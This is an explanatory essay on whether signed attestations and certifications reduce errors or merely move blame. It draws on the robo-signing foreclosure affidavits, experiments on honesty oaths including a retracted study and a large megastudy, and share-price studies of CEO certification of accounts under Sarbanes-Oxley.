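# Do attestation and certification requirements change behaviour or only shift liability?

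## How a signature could reduce errors, and how it could only move blame

A sign-off is any required signature, tick or declaration that a piece of work is accurate, safe or done. Chief executives sign off their companies' accounts, surgical teams complete a checklist for each operation, lawyers sign what they file in court, and lawmakers have begun to ask for similar statements from the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators, judges and editors often add a sign-off after something has gone wrong. It may make people check the work more carefully, or it may only make a named person answerable for the work without changing how it is done.

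Requiring a signature doesn't ensure that the signer has checked the document. Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC, a large American mortgage company, which gave these sworn written statements to courts when it wanted to foreclose on a home. The affidavit rule was meant to ensure that someone who knew the file would vouch for it. In June 2010, Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported from his deposition that neither he nor his team checked that the information was accurate, and that no notary watched him sign. The ABA Journal calculated that at 10,000 a month, he had a minute and a half for each document.

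Banks insisted that practices like these had led to no wrongful foreclosures, but the inspector general of the US housing department did find faults in the paperwork at five major banks. *HUD Inspector General’s Reports on Foreclosure Handling Process*, by the lawyer Philip Stein (2012), lists foreclosures without proper documents, wrong figures for what borrowers owed, and forged signatures. The inspector general's reports came out alongside a $25 billion settlement with those banks.

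### Attestation, certification and disclosure

Stephan's affidavits were attestations, meaning signed statements by a person or organisation about its own work. Outside certification is a statement about an organisation's work by a separate auditor, assessor or verifier. NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction for manufactured goods. A maker who vouches for its own product issues a "supplier's declaration of conformity", and only an independent body issues a certification. According to its guide, people generally use the supplier's declaration where a faulty product would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist for selling one, or where someone can remove it from the market.

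A disclosure duty is less demanding than an attestation requirement because the person must say what she did or used but doesn't have to vouch for the result. A lawyer makes a disclosure when she tells a judge that she drafted a brief with AI, while telling the judge that every case in it exists would be an attestation.

People who draft statutes use "certify" for almost any of this. The U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (2011) lets a person replace a sworn statement with one that begins "I declare (or certify, verify, or state) under penalty of perjury", and each verb has the same legal force. A law that demands a "certification" may therefore require only the signer's own word. To prevent this confusion, Electropedia's *first-party attestation* entry marks "self-certification" as a term to avoid, because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies.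 The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, also notes in its definition of attestation that the assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The legal force must come from elsewhere, such as a perjury statute, a contract or a regulator's power to fine.

### Five ways a sign-off could reduce errors

The simplest way a signature could reduce errors is by prompting the signer to read the statement and remember what it commits her to. This fails if she signs without reading. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank, for example, testified that she spent no more than 30 seconds on each foreclosure document and did not read each one before signing.

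A sign-off can also lead the signer to gather information she otherwise wouldn't have. An executive who must vouch for a figure may ask where it came from, and her staff may pass the question down until somebody finds a mistake. Any value a sign-off has plausibly comes largely from this checking, since nobody can fix an error before finding it. But a signer can delegate the work. Johnson-Seck relied on an outside contractor to vet the documents. At Chase, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, supervisors acknowledged routinely certifying personal knowledge of documents without reviewing the sources behind them.

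Self-interest can also motivate a signer to be accurate. A named signer can lose money, a licence or a career over a false statement, whereas an anonymous employee in a large department can usually expect the department to take the blame. The strength of this motive depends on the numbers set out in the model below.

A signature can be a credible signal to outsiders. A judge cannot audit every mortgage file and a buyer cannot inspect every factory, so both rely on somebody's word. They learn something from a signature only if signing is riskier for a careless person than for a careful one. If everyone signs, and those who sign falsely face no penalty, the judge learns nothing from the signature.

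Finally, a signature gives an enforcer a statement to check. Proving that a particular statement was false is often easier than proving that a company did its work badly, which can take years and a lot of expertise. This is the one mechanism that clearly affected GMAC. Thomas Cox, a retired Maine lawyer defending a homeowner without pay, noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath. Stephan's answers helped to halt foreclosures in 23 states. Inside Mortgage Finance's *After Long Delay, HUD Issues 'Robo' Audit Results* (2012) reported that the housing department's inspector general had also concluded that the servicers may have exposed themselves to liability under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. All of this came after the bad affidavits had reached the courts, and its effect on later conduct was patchy. ProPublica found GMAC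 still relying on documents that Stephan had signed.

### Where the blame can go

A liability shift changes who bears legal or professional blame for an error, whether or not errors become rarer. A sign-off can move blame from an organisation to an individual. The press used the name "robo-signers" for Stephan and other employees, although their employers had set the volume of work and the number of people doing it. The inspector general found that supervisors at each of the five servicers knew of the violations in many instances. The $25 billion settlement did at least impose a large cost on the banks.

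Blame can also move down the hierarchy. An executive who has to sign can first require each manager beneath her to sign a matching statement. This may prompt managers to report problems, or it may only give her someone else to blame. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". If her staff had said the same of the clerks below them, there might have been nobody in the chain who had opened a file.

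A company that sells a tool can shift blame to its users by having them tick a box to confirm that they have checked the tool's output. If the output turns out to be wrong, the user is already at fault on paper, and no one may ever ask whether she had the time or the means to check it.

The most awkward case is when blame shifts away from anyone who can say they did not know. Many sign-offs include a knowledge qualifier, such as "to the best of my knowledge", that limits what the signer vouches for. This is reasonable, because nobody can personally guarantee the work of thousands of people, and without the qualifier the most scrupulous candidates might refuse to sign. But if the law punishes only errors that the signer knew about, a signer who never opens the file risks nothing. If she opens it, she spends time and money and may find a problem that she must either fix or knowingly conceal.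 A duty to make reasonable inquiries before signing fixes much of this, since failing to look then becomes a breach in itself.

### When care pays

A small model makes the incentives easier to see. Let p0 be the chance that the work contains a serious error if the signer takes no care, and p1 the lower chance if she does. Let c be the cost of taking care, and D the penalty she suffers if someone catches her in a false statement, including fines, lost income and damage to her reputation. The detection probability d is the chance that someone finds a false or careless statement and traces it to her.

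Without care her expected penalty is d × p0 × D. With care it is d × p1 × D, and she has also spent c. Care is the cheaper course when

d × (p0 − p1) × D > c

If a $20,000 check cuts the risk of error from 10% to 4% and the penalty is $5 million, the check lowers the signer's expected penalty by d × 0.06 × $5 million, or d × $300,000, where d is the chance that an error is penalized. That exceeds $20,000 only if d is above about 6.7%. Below that, a signer who thinks only of her own costs skips the check and signs anyway.

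A bar of 6.7% looks low for corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that about a third of frauds at large US companies come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in the Enron scandal suddenly put its former clients under heavy scrutiny. They compared how often existing frauds surfaced at those companies and at others to infer how many normally stay hidden. A third is, if anything, too high, because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some frauds. The chance that the trail reaches one named signer must also be smaller than the chance that a fraud surfaces at all. And large listed companies have short-sellers, journalists and class-action lawyers looking for their mistakes, while foreclosure files had far fewer readers. A former legal assistant at one Florida law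 firm testified that mistakes in its files went uncorrected because staff assumed a judge would not notice. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct.

Insurance and indemnity lower D, because only the part of the penalty that the signer pays herself affects her behaviour. If her employer promises to cover 80% of a $5 million penalty, her D drops to $1 million and the break-even detection probability rises from 6.7% to 33%. At 95% cover, her D is $250,000 and the check is not worth its cost to her even if detection is certain, because it saves her $15,000 on average and costs $20,000. The victim may still receive full compensation, which is a benefit, but the signer has lost most of her financial reason to be careful.

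Insurance for directors and officers does not cover executives convicted in court, and Dyck and colleagues give this as the reason all the alleged frauds in their data settled before a verdict. The exclusion therefore seems to have less effect than it might, since both sides have reason to settle while the insurer is still paying. An insurer can restore some of the incentive to take care by charging careless clients more.

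The model leaves out conscience, and a good professional will often check even without the threat of a penalty. Still, it shows how shifting liability can itself change behaviour, because putting D on the signer gives her a reason to spend c. Whether it does so depends largely on whether the person blamed is able to take care. If a proper review of each file took half an hour, Stephan's 10,000 documents would have needed 5,000 hours a month, the work of about thirty people. No penalty could have made Stephan do that alone. He could have refused to sign, but only GMAC could have hired enough people to review the files.

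### Paper compliance

Many rules excuse a signer who took reasonable care, even if the work turns out to be wrong. In the model, this strengthens the incentive to check because a careful signer no longer faces d × p1 × D. The check then pays whenever d × p0 × D exceeds c, and the break-even detection probability falls from 6.7% to 4%. But a court or regulator has to judge afterwards who was careful. If it accepts a completed form as proof, and the form costs $500 to fill in, the signer can get the same protection for $500 as she would from the real check for $20,000. Completing the required form without doing the work it stands for is called paper compliance.

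Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their rules, departments and procedures because outsiders expect to see them, whether or not they help with the work. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence, regardless of whether anyone enforces them. Another is the econometric forecast that nobody reads or believes, which reassures investors beforehand and lets managers show after a failure that their procedures were prudent. Because the formal rules conflict with the practical work, organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection then becomes ceremonial, since a real inspection would expose the gap. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments accept credentials at face value because this is more comfortable than checking.

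Their argument implies that decoupling should be worst where output quality is hard to judge, as in schools, and mildest where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. The paper supports its propositions with illustrations rather than measurements. Meyer and Rowan also thought ceremony could be useful. They suggested that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's official story also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

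In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting professor Michael Power asked why checking had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and traced this to political demands for accountability. His later lecture, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), separates primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts are wrong, from secondary risk, the danger that an error poses to the professional responsible for preventing it. Power argued that professionals were putting more and more effort into managing secondary risk. University references, for example, had become blander and less informative, and observers expected British accountants and lawyers to flood the authorities with defensive reports under new money-laundering rules.

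In the model's terms, these professionals change their behaviour in response to D, but they do so through disclaimers and records, which do not lower p0. Power also doubted that liability law was the main cause of these defensive habits. He thought that reforming it would reduce them only slightly, because they had become part of how organisations operate. His evidence is mostly observation from within one profession, and he does not measure how much checking the paperwork displaced. If he is right, however, a legislator who adjusts the penalties should expect a slower response than the formula implies.

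### What evidence would separate the two answers

Testing whether a sign-off reduces errors requires counting errors, such as wrong figures in accounts, patients who die or suffer complications, and citations to cases that do not exist. If a regulator reports that 98% of firms have filed their statements, that figure measures only filing, and GMAC would have scored well on it. Errors are hard to count because decoupled organisations tend not to collect such figures. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their own cure rates.

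Showing that a signature reduced errors also requires a comparison group. Sign-offs usually arrive after a scandal, along with new budgets, new inspectors and frightened managers, so errors might have fallen without any signature. The best evidence comes from an experiment that assigns the sign-off at random. Without one, a researcher can compare similar organisations on either side of the requirement's size threshold or start date.

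Only errors that come to light can be counted, so the observed error rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. Suppose a new sign-off cuts the true rate from 10% to 8%, but the scrutiny that comes with it raises detection from a third to a half. Observed errors rise from 3.3% to 4%, and the rule appears to have failed even though it reduced errors. If signers instead become afraid and hide their mistakes, so that detection falls from a third to a fifth, observed errors drop from 3.3% to 2% with no improvement in the work. Dyck and colleagues could get around this problem because Andersen's collapse changed the scrutiny of frauds that were already under way, which left no time for deterrence to affect them. Few sign-off rules coincide with such an event, so studies of them have to use other methods, such as auditing a random sample of the work whether or not anyone has complained.

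The foreclosure depositions do not meet these standards. They show that signers did not check, and that a lawyer could prove this by asking the right questions. They contain no count of wrongful foreclosures with and without the affidavit rule, so the requirement, though badly abused, may still have stopped some bad cases from reaching a judge.

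## Experiments on honesty pledges and oaths

Experiments on honesty pledges have the comparison group that the foreclosure cases lacked. A researcher gives people a chance to make money by lying, asks a random half of them to sign a promise to be truthful, and counts the lies in both halves. A false signature usually has no consequences for the signer, and she already knows the truth, so she has nothing to look up. These experiments therefore test little more than the first of the five ways a sign-off could reduce errors, which is by reminding the signer what she is committing to.

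### Signing at the top of the form

The field's most famous result came from a paper that its journal has since retracted. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman (2012), in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed in the usual place at the bottom. The theory was that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have the chance to cheat.

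In the first of three studies, 101 people solved number puzzles at a dollar per puzzle and reported their own scores. They entered their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form and signed a declaration that the return was correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Of those who signed at the bottom of the form, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. The second study was a similar experiment with 60 people. The third used mileage forms from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) than those who signed at the bottom, which the authors took as a sign of honesty.

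Governments around the world tried to apply the 2012 finding that signing first reduces dishonesty, and one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move its signature box. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six failed attempts to find the effect, with a total of 5,794 participants. The team included all five of the original authors. Five of the experiments, with 444, 408, 442, 743 and 2,522 people, used die rolls or anagrams and a mix of paper and online forms. The sixth repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people. In the original, signing first had reduced the overclaiming of puzzle scores by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

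Kristal and colleagues also found that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. Odometer readings averaged about 75,000 miles for customers who would sign at the bottom and about 60,000 for those who would sign at the top. Random assignment should almost never produce a gap that large among 13,488 people. The researchers suspected that the randomisation had failed, and they posted the data online.

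A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file, found a bigger problem, and published it in 2021 with the research blog Data Colada. Customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles between the two odometer readings as 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. People often round a mileage when they write it down by hand. The earlier readings contained many round numbers, but the later ones had no more than chance would produce. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and appeared to be copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who.

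The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors on the website Many Co-Authors (2023). The blog post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) later presented evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too. Hidden information in the spreadsheet indicated that someone had moved participants by hand from one group to another, and the out-of-place rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

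This evidence concerns where people sign, but a legislator considering a new attestation needs to know whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues said they had not settled that question. Only one of their six experiments, the die-rolling one, included a no-signature group, and its members cheated about as much as the participants who signed.

### Twenty-one oaths and a 35% tax

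A much larger experiment did compare signing with not signing. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran what they call a megastudy, which tests many interventions on the same population with the same measure of success. Their paper, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Nature Human Behaviour*. Forty-four researchers proposed 98 interventions, and the group voted to keep 20 oaths. They added a plain oath and a control condition with no oath, then randomly assigned 21,506 people in the UK and US to the 22 conditions.

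The preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024) describes a game in which participants sorted numbers into odd and even in four rounds of up to 30 seconds, earning a penny for every second left on the clock. They then reported their earnings, and the researchers took 35% of the reported amount as a tax and gave it to the Red Cross. A person who earned £1 kept 65 pence if she told the truth and the whole pound if she reported zero. The researchers knew what everyone had earned but did not punish anyone for lying.

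About two-thirds of the 953 people who were given no oath reported everything they had earned, while 9.4% claimed to have earned nothing. The table compares this group with the groups given seven of the oaths. Each oath consisted of the words quoted or described in the table followed by the plain oath, except for the plain oath itself, the "honor" oath and the one about "my final income".

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who underreported | Tax lost |
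|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Plain: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain oath, but about "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | 13.0% |
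| Dishonest reporting is a "fraudulent way of getting money" | 88.2% | 22.2% | 13.7% |
| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance compared with no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. (These estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw gaps in the table.) The most effective oath named the exact thing that people could lie about, and it cut the lost tax by 47%. Luck probably inflated its 8.5-point estimate, since it was the best of 21, and Zickfeld and colleagues put the effect at 7.4 points after correcting for this. Across all the oaths, average compliance was 3.9 points higher than without one.

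The successful oaths mostly told people what counted as lying, that it was against the rules, or whom it would hurt. Two other successful oaths cited what most people do or approve of, and another was a long pledge written by ChatGPT. Oaths that appealed to honour, character, empathy or trust did not do significantly better than no oath. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that precise wording makes it harder for people to excuse a lie to themselves. They also note that participants were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, and that appeals to trust might work better in public.

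The plain oath was not among the ten. Its wording is the closest to the boilerplate on ordinary forms, so an organisation that adds a standard honesty declaration to its paperwork should not expect it to halve dishonesty. However, none of the 20 more elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain one once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Specific wording probably helps, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the best oaths work better than no oath.

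All 21 comparisons use the same no-oath group, whose average has a margin of error of about two points either way. If those 953 people happened to be slightly less honest than the other participants, every oath would look slightly more effective than it is. The study also had no group that read the same sentences without committing to them. A notice on the screen saying that misreporting is forbidden might work just as well as an oath, in which case the promise adds nothing.

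Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work. When 34 of the project's own researchers predicted the effect of each oath, the correlation between their average predictions and the real effects was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.17 for outside behavioural scientists and 0.18 for members of the public and finance and insurance workers. No group identified the most effective oath. The project's researchers were better at predicting the general size of the effects, with an average error of 3.5 points against 8.8 for the public, but 3.5 points is nearly as large as the average effect. Drafters who rely on professional instinct to word an attestation are therefore probably guessing.

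Earlier experiments also mostly suggest that oaths reduce dishonesty, though their results vary widely. A meta-analysis that Zickfeld and colleagues cite combined 124 results and found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. Zickfeld and colleagues' own average was 0.09. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of seven studies, also found that oaths reduced dishonesty but that a commitment to another person did not.

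*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* shows that much lying can remain after an oath. Paid online workers reported how many heads they had got in ten coin flips. Of those who took no oath, 122 (17.8%) reported ten heads, compared with 88 (12.9%) of those who took one. Ten heads should come up about once in 1,024 attempts, so if everyone had been honest, each group would probably have had at most one such report.

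Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, found no effect. Almost 700 people drew a number from one to six on a computer and received €5 if they reported a five. Some had first signed a statement acknowledging "the principles of ethically sound behavior", and others a promise to follow the rules, with a warning that violators could lose access to future experiments. About 32% cheated, whether they had signed the statement, the promise or nothing. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of three or four percentage points, so the result doesn't contradict the megastudy's average, but it does make a large general effect unlikely.

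The history of that experiment is a reason for caution about the effects of wording. An earlier version, *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), reported that a morally charged declaration increased honesty and that a neutral one with a threat of punishment reduced it. Referees raised concerns about the sample size and about participants guessing what the experimenters wanted. The researchers redesigned the experiment and registered their plan in advance, and both effects disappeared.

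### Exams and tax returns

Field tests involve stakes that people care about more than pennies, and their results are worse for pledges. For *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024) asked some undergraduates taking a real exam to sign a declaration that began "I hereby declare that I will not use unauthorized materials during the exam" and also ruled out giving or receiving help. They measured copying by comparing the multiple-choice answers of students sitting next to each other with those of students sitting apart. Students who sit apart can't copy from each other, so extra similarity between neighbours is a sign of cheating, even if no invigilator noticed it.

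Under ordinary monitoring, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs had copied. The declaration doubled cheating relative to the control group. Close monitoring eliminated it.

Further experiments by Cagala and colleagues suggested that the declaration increased cheating by weakening the norm of academic integrity. A student who has to promise not to cheat may conclude that many of her classmates do. *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, traced the effect to students of below-average ability and offered a second explanation, reactance, which is the urge to do something because somebody has forbidden it. The later laboratory work counts against reactance, since people who scored high on a standard measure of it did not respond differently to signing.

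The doubling comes from one field experiment, which is too little evidence to assume that declarations usually backfire. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* describes another randomised test with college students, in which honesty statements did not significantly change exam results. Exam results are an imprecise measure of cheating, though, because they also depend on how much students know.

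The largest test by far took place on Guatemala's tax website and covered 627,242 taxpayers and 3.2 million returns. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, added messages to the pop-up window that appeared just before the tax form, where taxpayers type distorted letters to prove they are human. One version made taxpayers enter their names under the words "I will fill out this form honestly". Five others mentioned legal proceedings against tax evaders, described what taxes pay for, or asked a question about punishment, public spending or the taxpayer's own honesty. A control group saw only the letters.

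None of the messages had a reliable effect on the amount of tax declared. The first time taxpayers saw the honesty declaration, they declared about 1% less than the control group, well within the margin of error. Across all returns, including those from people who had already seen one or more of the messages, those shown it declared about 4% more, which was also not statistically significant. A small benefit is therefore possible, and even a 2% increase would be worthwhile for a tax authority because the message costs almost nothing.

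Kettle and colleagues suspect that people ignored the pop-up in their hurry to reach the form, since even the warning about legal proceedings had no effect. Guatemala also rarely prosecutes people who fail to declare, so those who do file may be the more honest ones. Kristal and colleagues point out that the tax form already had a signature box at the end for everyone. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a second signature, which is probably smaller than the effect of the first.

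At least one success has been reported outside the laboratory. The median sales that vendors declared rose after a US government team added a signature prompt to the start of the declaration form, which previously had none. Kristal and colleagues could find no further statistical information about this result, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves.

### Routine signatures at work

How far the megastudy applies to a compliance officer or a surgeon depends partly on the stakes. Participants could earn at most £1.20 from the sorting task, of which at most 42 pence could come from lying. A professional who admits to a problem may lose a bonus or a client, and there is little reason to think that an oath which stops people lying for a few pence would stop them lying to avoid that loss. On the other hand, an oath might have more effect in a workplace where false reports are common.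 Three-quarters of the participants were completely honest, which left the oaths little to improve, and the oaths had more effect on men, who lied more than women to begin with.

A more basic difference is that everyone in these experiments knew the truth. Each player had just seen her earnings on the screen and only had to decide whether to lie. Many failures in organisations involve people who sign without knowing whether the statement is true, as Stephan did with his foreclosure affidavits. A promise to be honest appeals to the signer's conscience, so it may not stop someone who sincerely believes that a file she has never opened is accurate.

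The megastudy's results on wording suggest a partial remedy. If the statement says "I opened this file and compared the balance with the bank's records" instead of "this file is accurate", a signer who skipped the work has to tell a plain lie. In IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who co-wrote the megastudy, similarly recommends that employers use oaths that spell out the particular behavior. He expects these oaths to be most useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. But specific wording did not stop the supervisors at Chase from falsely certifying personal knowledge of documents. People who sign hundreds of such statements a week can get used to that kind of lie too.

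The most important question for routine attestations is whether oaths keep working after many repetitions. The megastudy could not answer it because each participant took one oath in one short session. There is some sign that the effect fades quickly. Compliance was about three points higher among people who took an oath immediately before reporting their income than among those who took it before the sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most. For the plain oath, average compliance was 87.3% when people took it just before reporting and 82.9% when they took it earlier, barely above the 82.3% with no oath. That comparison involves fewer than a thousand people, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that timing mattered more for some oaths than for others. Zickfeld and colleagues say it is still unclear how long the effects last.

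Small businesses in Guatemala file VAT returns every month, so they are a closer match for professionals who repeatedly sign the same statement. The declaration had no clear effect on them either the first time or later, so the trial can't show whether an effect would fade with repetition.

Kettle and colleagues suggest that signing on a screen may also mean less to people than signing on paper, but the evidence is mixed. In the megastudy, retyping an oath was no better on average than ticking a box, which is what most workplace systems ask for. For the most effective oath, however, retyping raised compliance by 12.6 points, compared with 5.0 for ticking.

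The Dutch banker's oath, a promise of ethical conduct by people who work in finance, comes closer to the kind of sign-off that regulators impose. Its effect is hard to isolate because professional oaths often come with penalties for breaking them, as Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* notes. If sworn bankers treated their customers better, the cause might be the promise, the threat of discipline, or the other rules that regulators introduced after the financial crisis. Separating these would require an experiment that randomly varied who swore the oath, or who was reminded of it before advising a customer, while keeping the penalties the same for everyone.

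Zickfeld told Scientific American that the megastudy team was talking to its local hospital about testing whether an oath makes people more likely to return borrowed medical equipment. The hospital could count the returned items itself rather than rely on self-reports.

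## Chief executives certifying company accounts after Enron

Unlike the participants in the pledge experiments, the chief executive of a large company usually can't tell from her own observation whether her statement is true, because thousands of people supply the figures in its accounts. In 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, American regulators and then Congress required chief executives to vouch for the accounts anyway. They hoped executives would ask more questions before signing, so studying these rules can show whether certification makes signers check the facts, as well as whether it makes them more honest.

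### What the executives sign

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, acted first. In June 2002 it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, all with yearly revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that their latest reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC's form, *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), opens with the words "To the best of my knowledge, based upon a review of the covered reports". Each officer then swore that the reports contained no untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to an investor, and left out nothing whose absence would make them misleading. The officers also had to state whether they had reviewed the oath with the board's audit committee.

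The SEC estimated that complying would take 25 hours on average. That is enough time to read the reports and question some of the staff who wrote them, but far too little to re-audit a company of that size.

Congress extended the idea to all public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Section 302, now in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no material untruth or omission and fairly presents the company's finances. The law calls this a certification, but it is an attestation in the sense used here.

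The same officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* put this requirement into effect in August 2002, and it has no knowledge qualifier. The officers have to evaluate the controls and tell the audit committee about any serious weakness in them, and about any fraud by people with an important role in them. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse, because an officer who says she did not know a figure was false must also explain why the controls she vouched for did not alert her.

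Section 906 added a separate certification to the criminal law. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects". This statement is not limited to what the officers know, but carelessness alone is not a crime under this section. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

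Section 404 covers a company's internal controls rather than its figures. Management must assess the controls each year and publish the result, and at larger companies an independent auditor must examine them too. The statute calls the auditor's report an attestation, but it is really certification by an outside party. The exemption from the auditor's check for smaller companies originally covered those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands.

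The 2002 rules were less new than the publicity suggested. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, pointed out that chief executives and finance chiefs already had to sign the annual report and were already liable for knowingly filing a fraudulent one and for inadequate controls. Any effect of the rules must therefore come from adding a more explicit signature to an existing one, much as in the Guatemalan tax trial.

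### How share prices reacted

The SEC (2002) found that officers of all but 16 of the 691 companies with an August 14 deadline had certified their reports. Its chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the procedures had "had the desired effect", but the 98% signing rate measures only how many companies' officers filed certifications. Many of the 16 were already notorious. CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002) listed Enron, WorldCom and the cable company Adelphia among them.

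Researchers used an event study to look for an effect in share prices. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare that estimate with its actual return on the day in question. The difference is the abnormal return.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal return for companies that certified, or for companies that missed the deadline on the day after it. They concluded that certification was a "non-event", most likely because investors could already tell which companies had reliable accounts. Romano cautioned that so few companies failed to certify that the study could easily have missed an effect on them, and that prices had probably fallen months earlier at companies whose accounts looked like Enron's.

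Griffin (2003), in work with David Lont, tested whether the same companies' shares moved more than usual in either direction. They did, around the date of the order, the passage of the Act and the companies' first certified filings, even compared with their filings in earlier years. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin attributed the swings to uncertainty about what certification would cost, and warned that if they persisted, companies would find it more expensive to raise money. A strong market reaction therefore does not necessarily mean that investors trusted the accounts more.

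Griffin and Lont also criticised the methods behind the "non-event" result. Bhattacharya and colleagues had compared the size of each day's price movement with an average that included the certification days, which makes an unusual day harder to spot. They had not allowed for earnings announcements that fell on some of the same dates. Their comparison of certifiers with non-certifiers was also weak, because most companies that missed the deadline filed later. An average return is informative only if investors mostly agree on whether a rule is good or bad news. If certification was good news for some companies and bad news for others, the average could be zero even though every share price moved.

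Chang and colleagues reported positive returns for companies that certified. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, also found gains, looking only at the 42 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) covered by the order. Their shares rose by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percent on the day they certified. Hirtle's explanation was that outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so its executives' word matters more to investors. Consistent with this, the banks with more of the riskiest and hardest-to-assess lending gained more.

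The size of the effect changed as Hirtle refined the analysis. In a 2005 revision with 40 banks, the gain on certification day was only 20 to 30 basis points and no longer statistically significant. Most of it came from the banks that signed early, especially the first two, North Fork and Hibernia, which rose by more than two percent on July 31. Other banks that had not yet signed also rose that day. Hirtle took this to mean that investors now expected them to sign too, and added the July 31 gain to each bank's gain on its own certification day. The total was 85 to 100 basis points. The 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover because they were too small, gained nothing on those dates, so general good news about banks is a less likely explanation. However, much of the evidence comes from investors' reaction to two banks on one day.

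These findings conflict less than they appear to. Like Bhattacharya and colleagues, a later version of Griffin and Lont's study found no average gain or loss, though the two studies differ on how much prices moved. The gain Hirtle found among 40 banks could easily disappear in an average of nearly 700 companies, most of which were not banks.

None of the studies directly measured whether executives did anything differently, as Romano noted in 2005. A share price moves when investors learn something unexpected, so if they were sure a company would sign, its signature would not move the price, even if its chief executive had spent July correcting the books. If the price did rise, investors may have been relieved about past accounts or may have expected better controls in future. Hirtle admits that these explanations are hard to separate. The one result that bears on later accounts is that analysts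 disagreed less about the certifying banks' future earnings in the following five quarters, compared with the smaller banks. That could mean the banks' accounts had become more informative, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was also in force by then.

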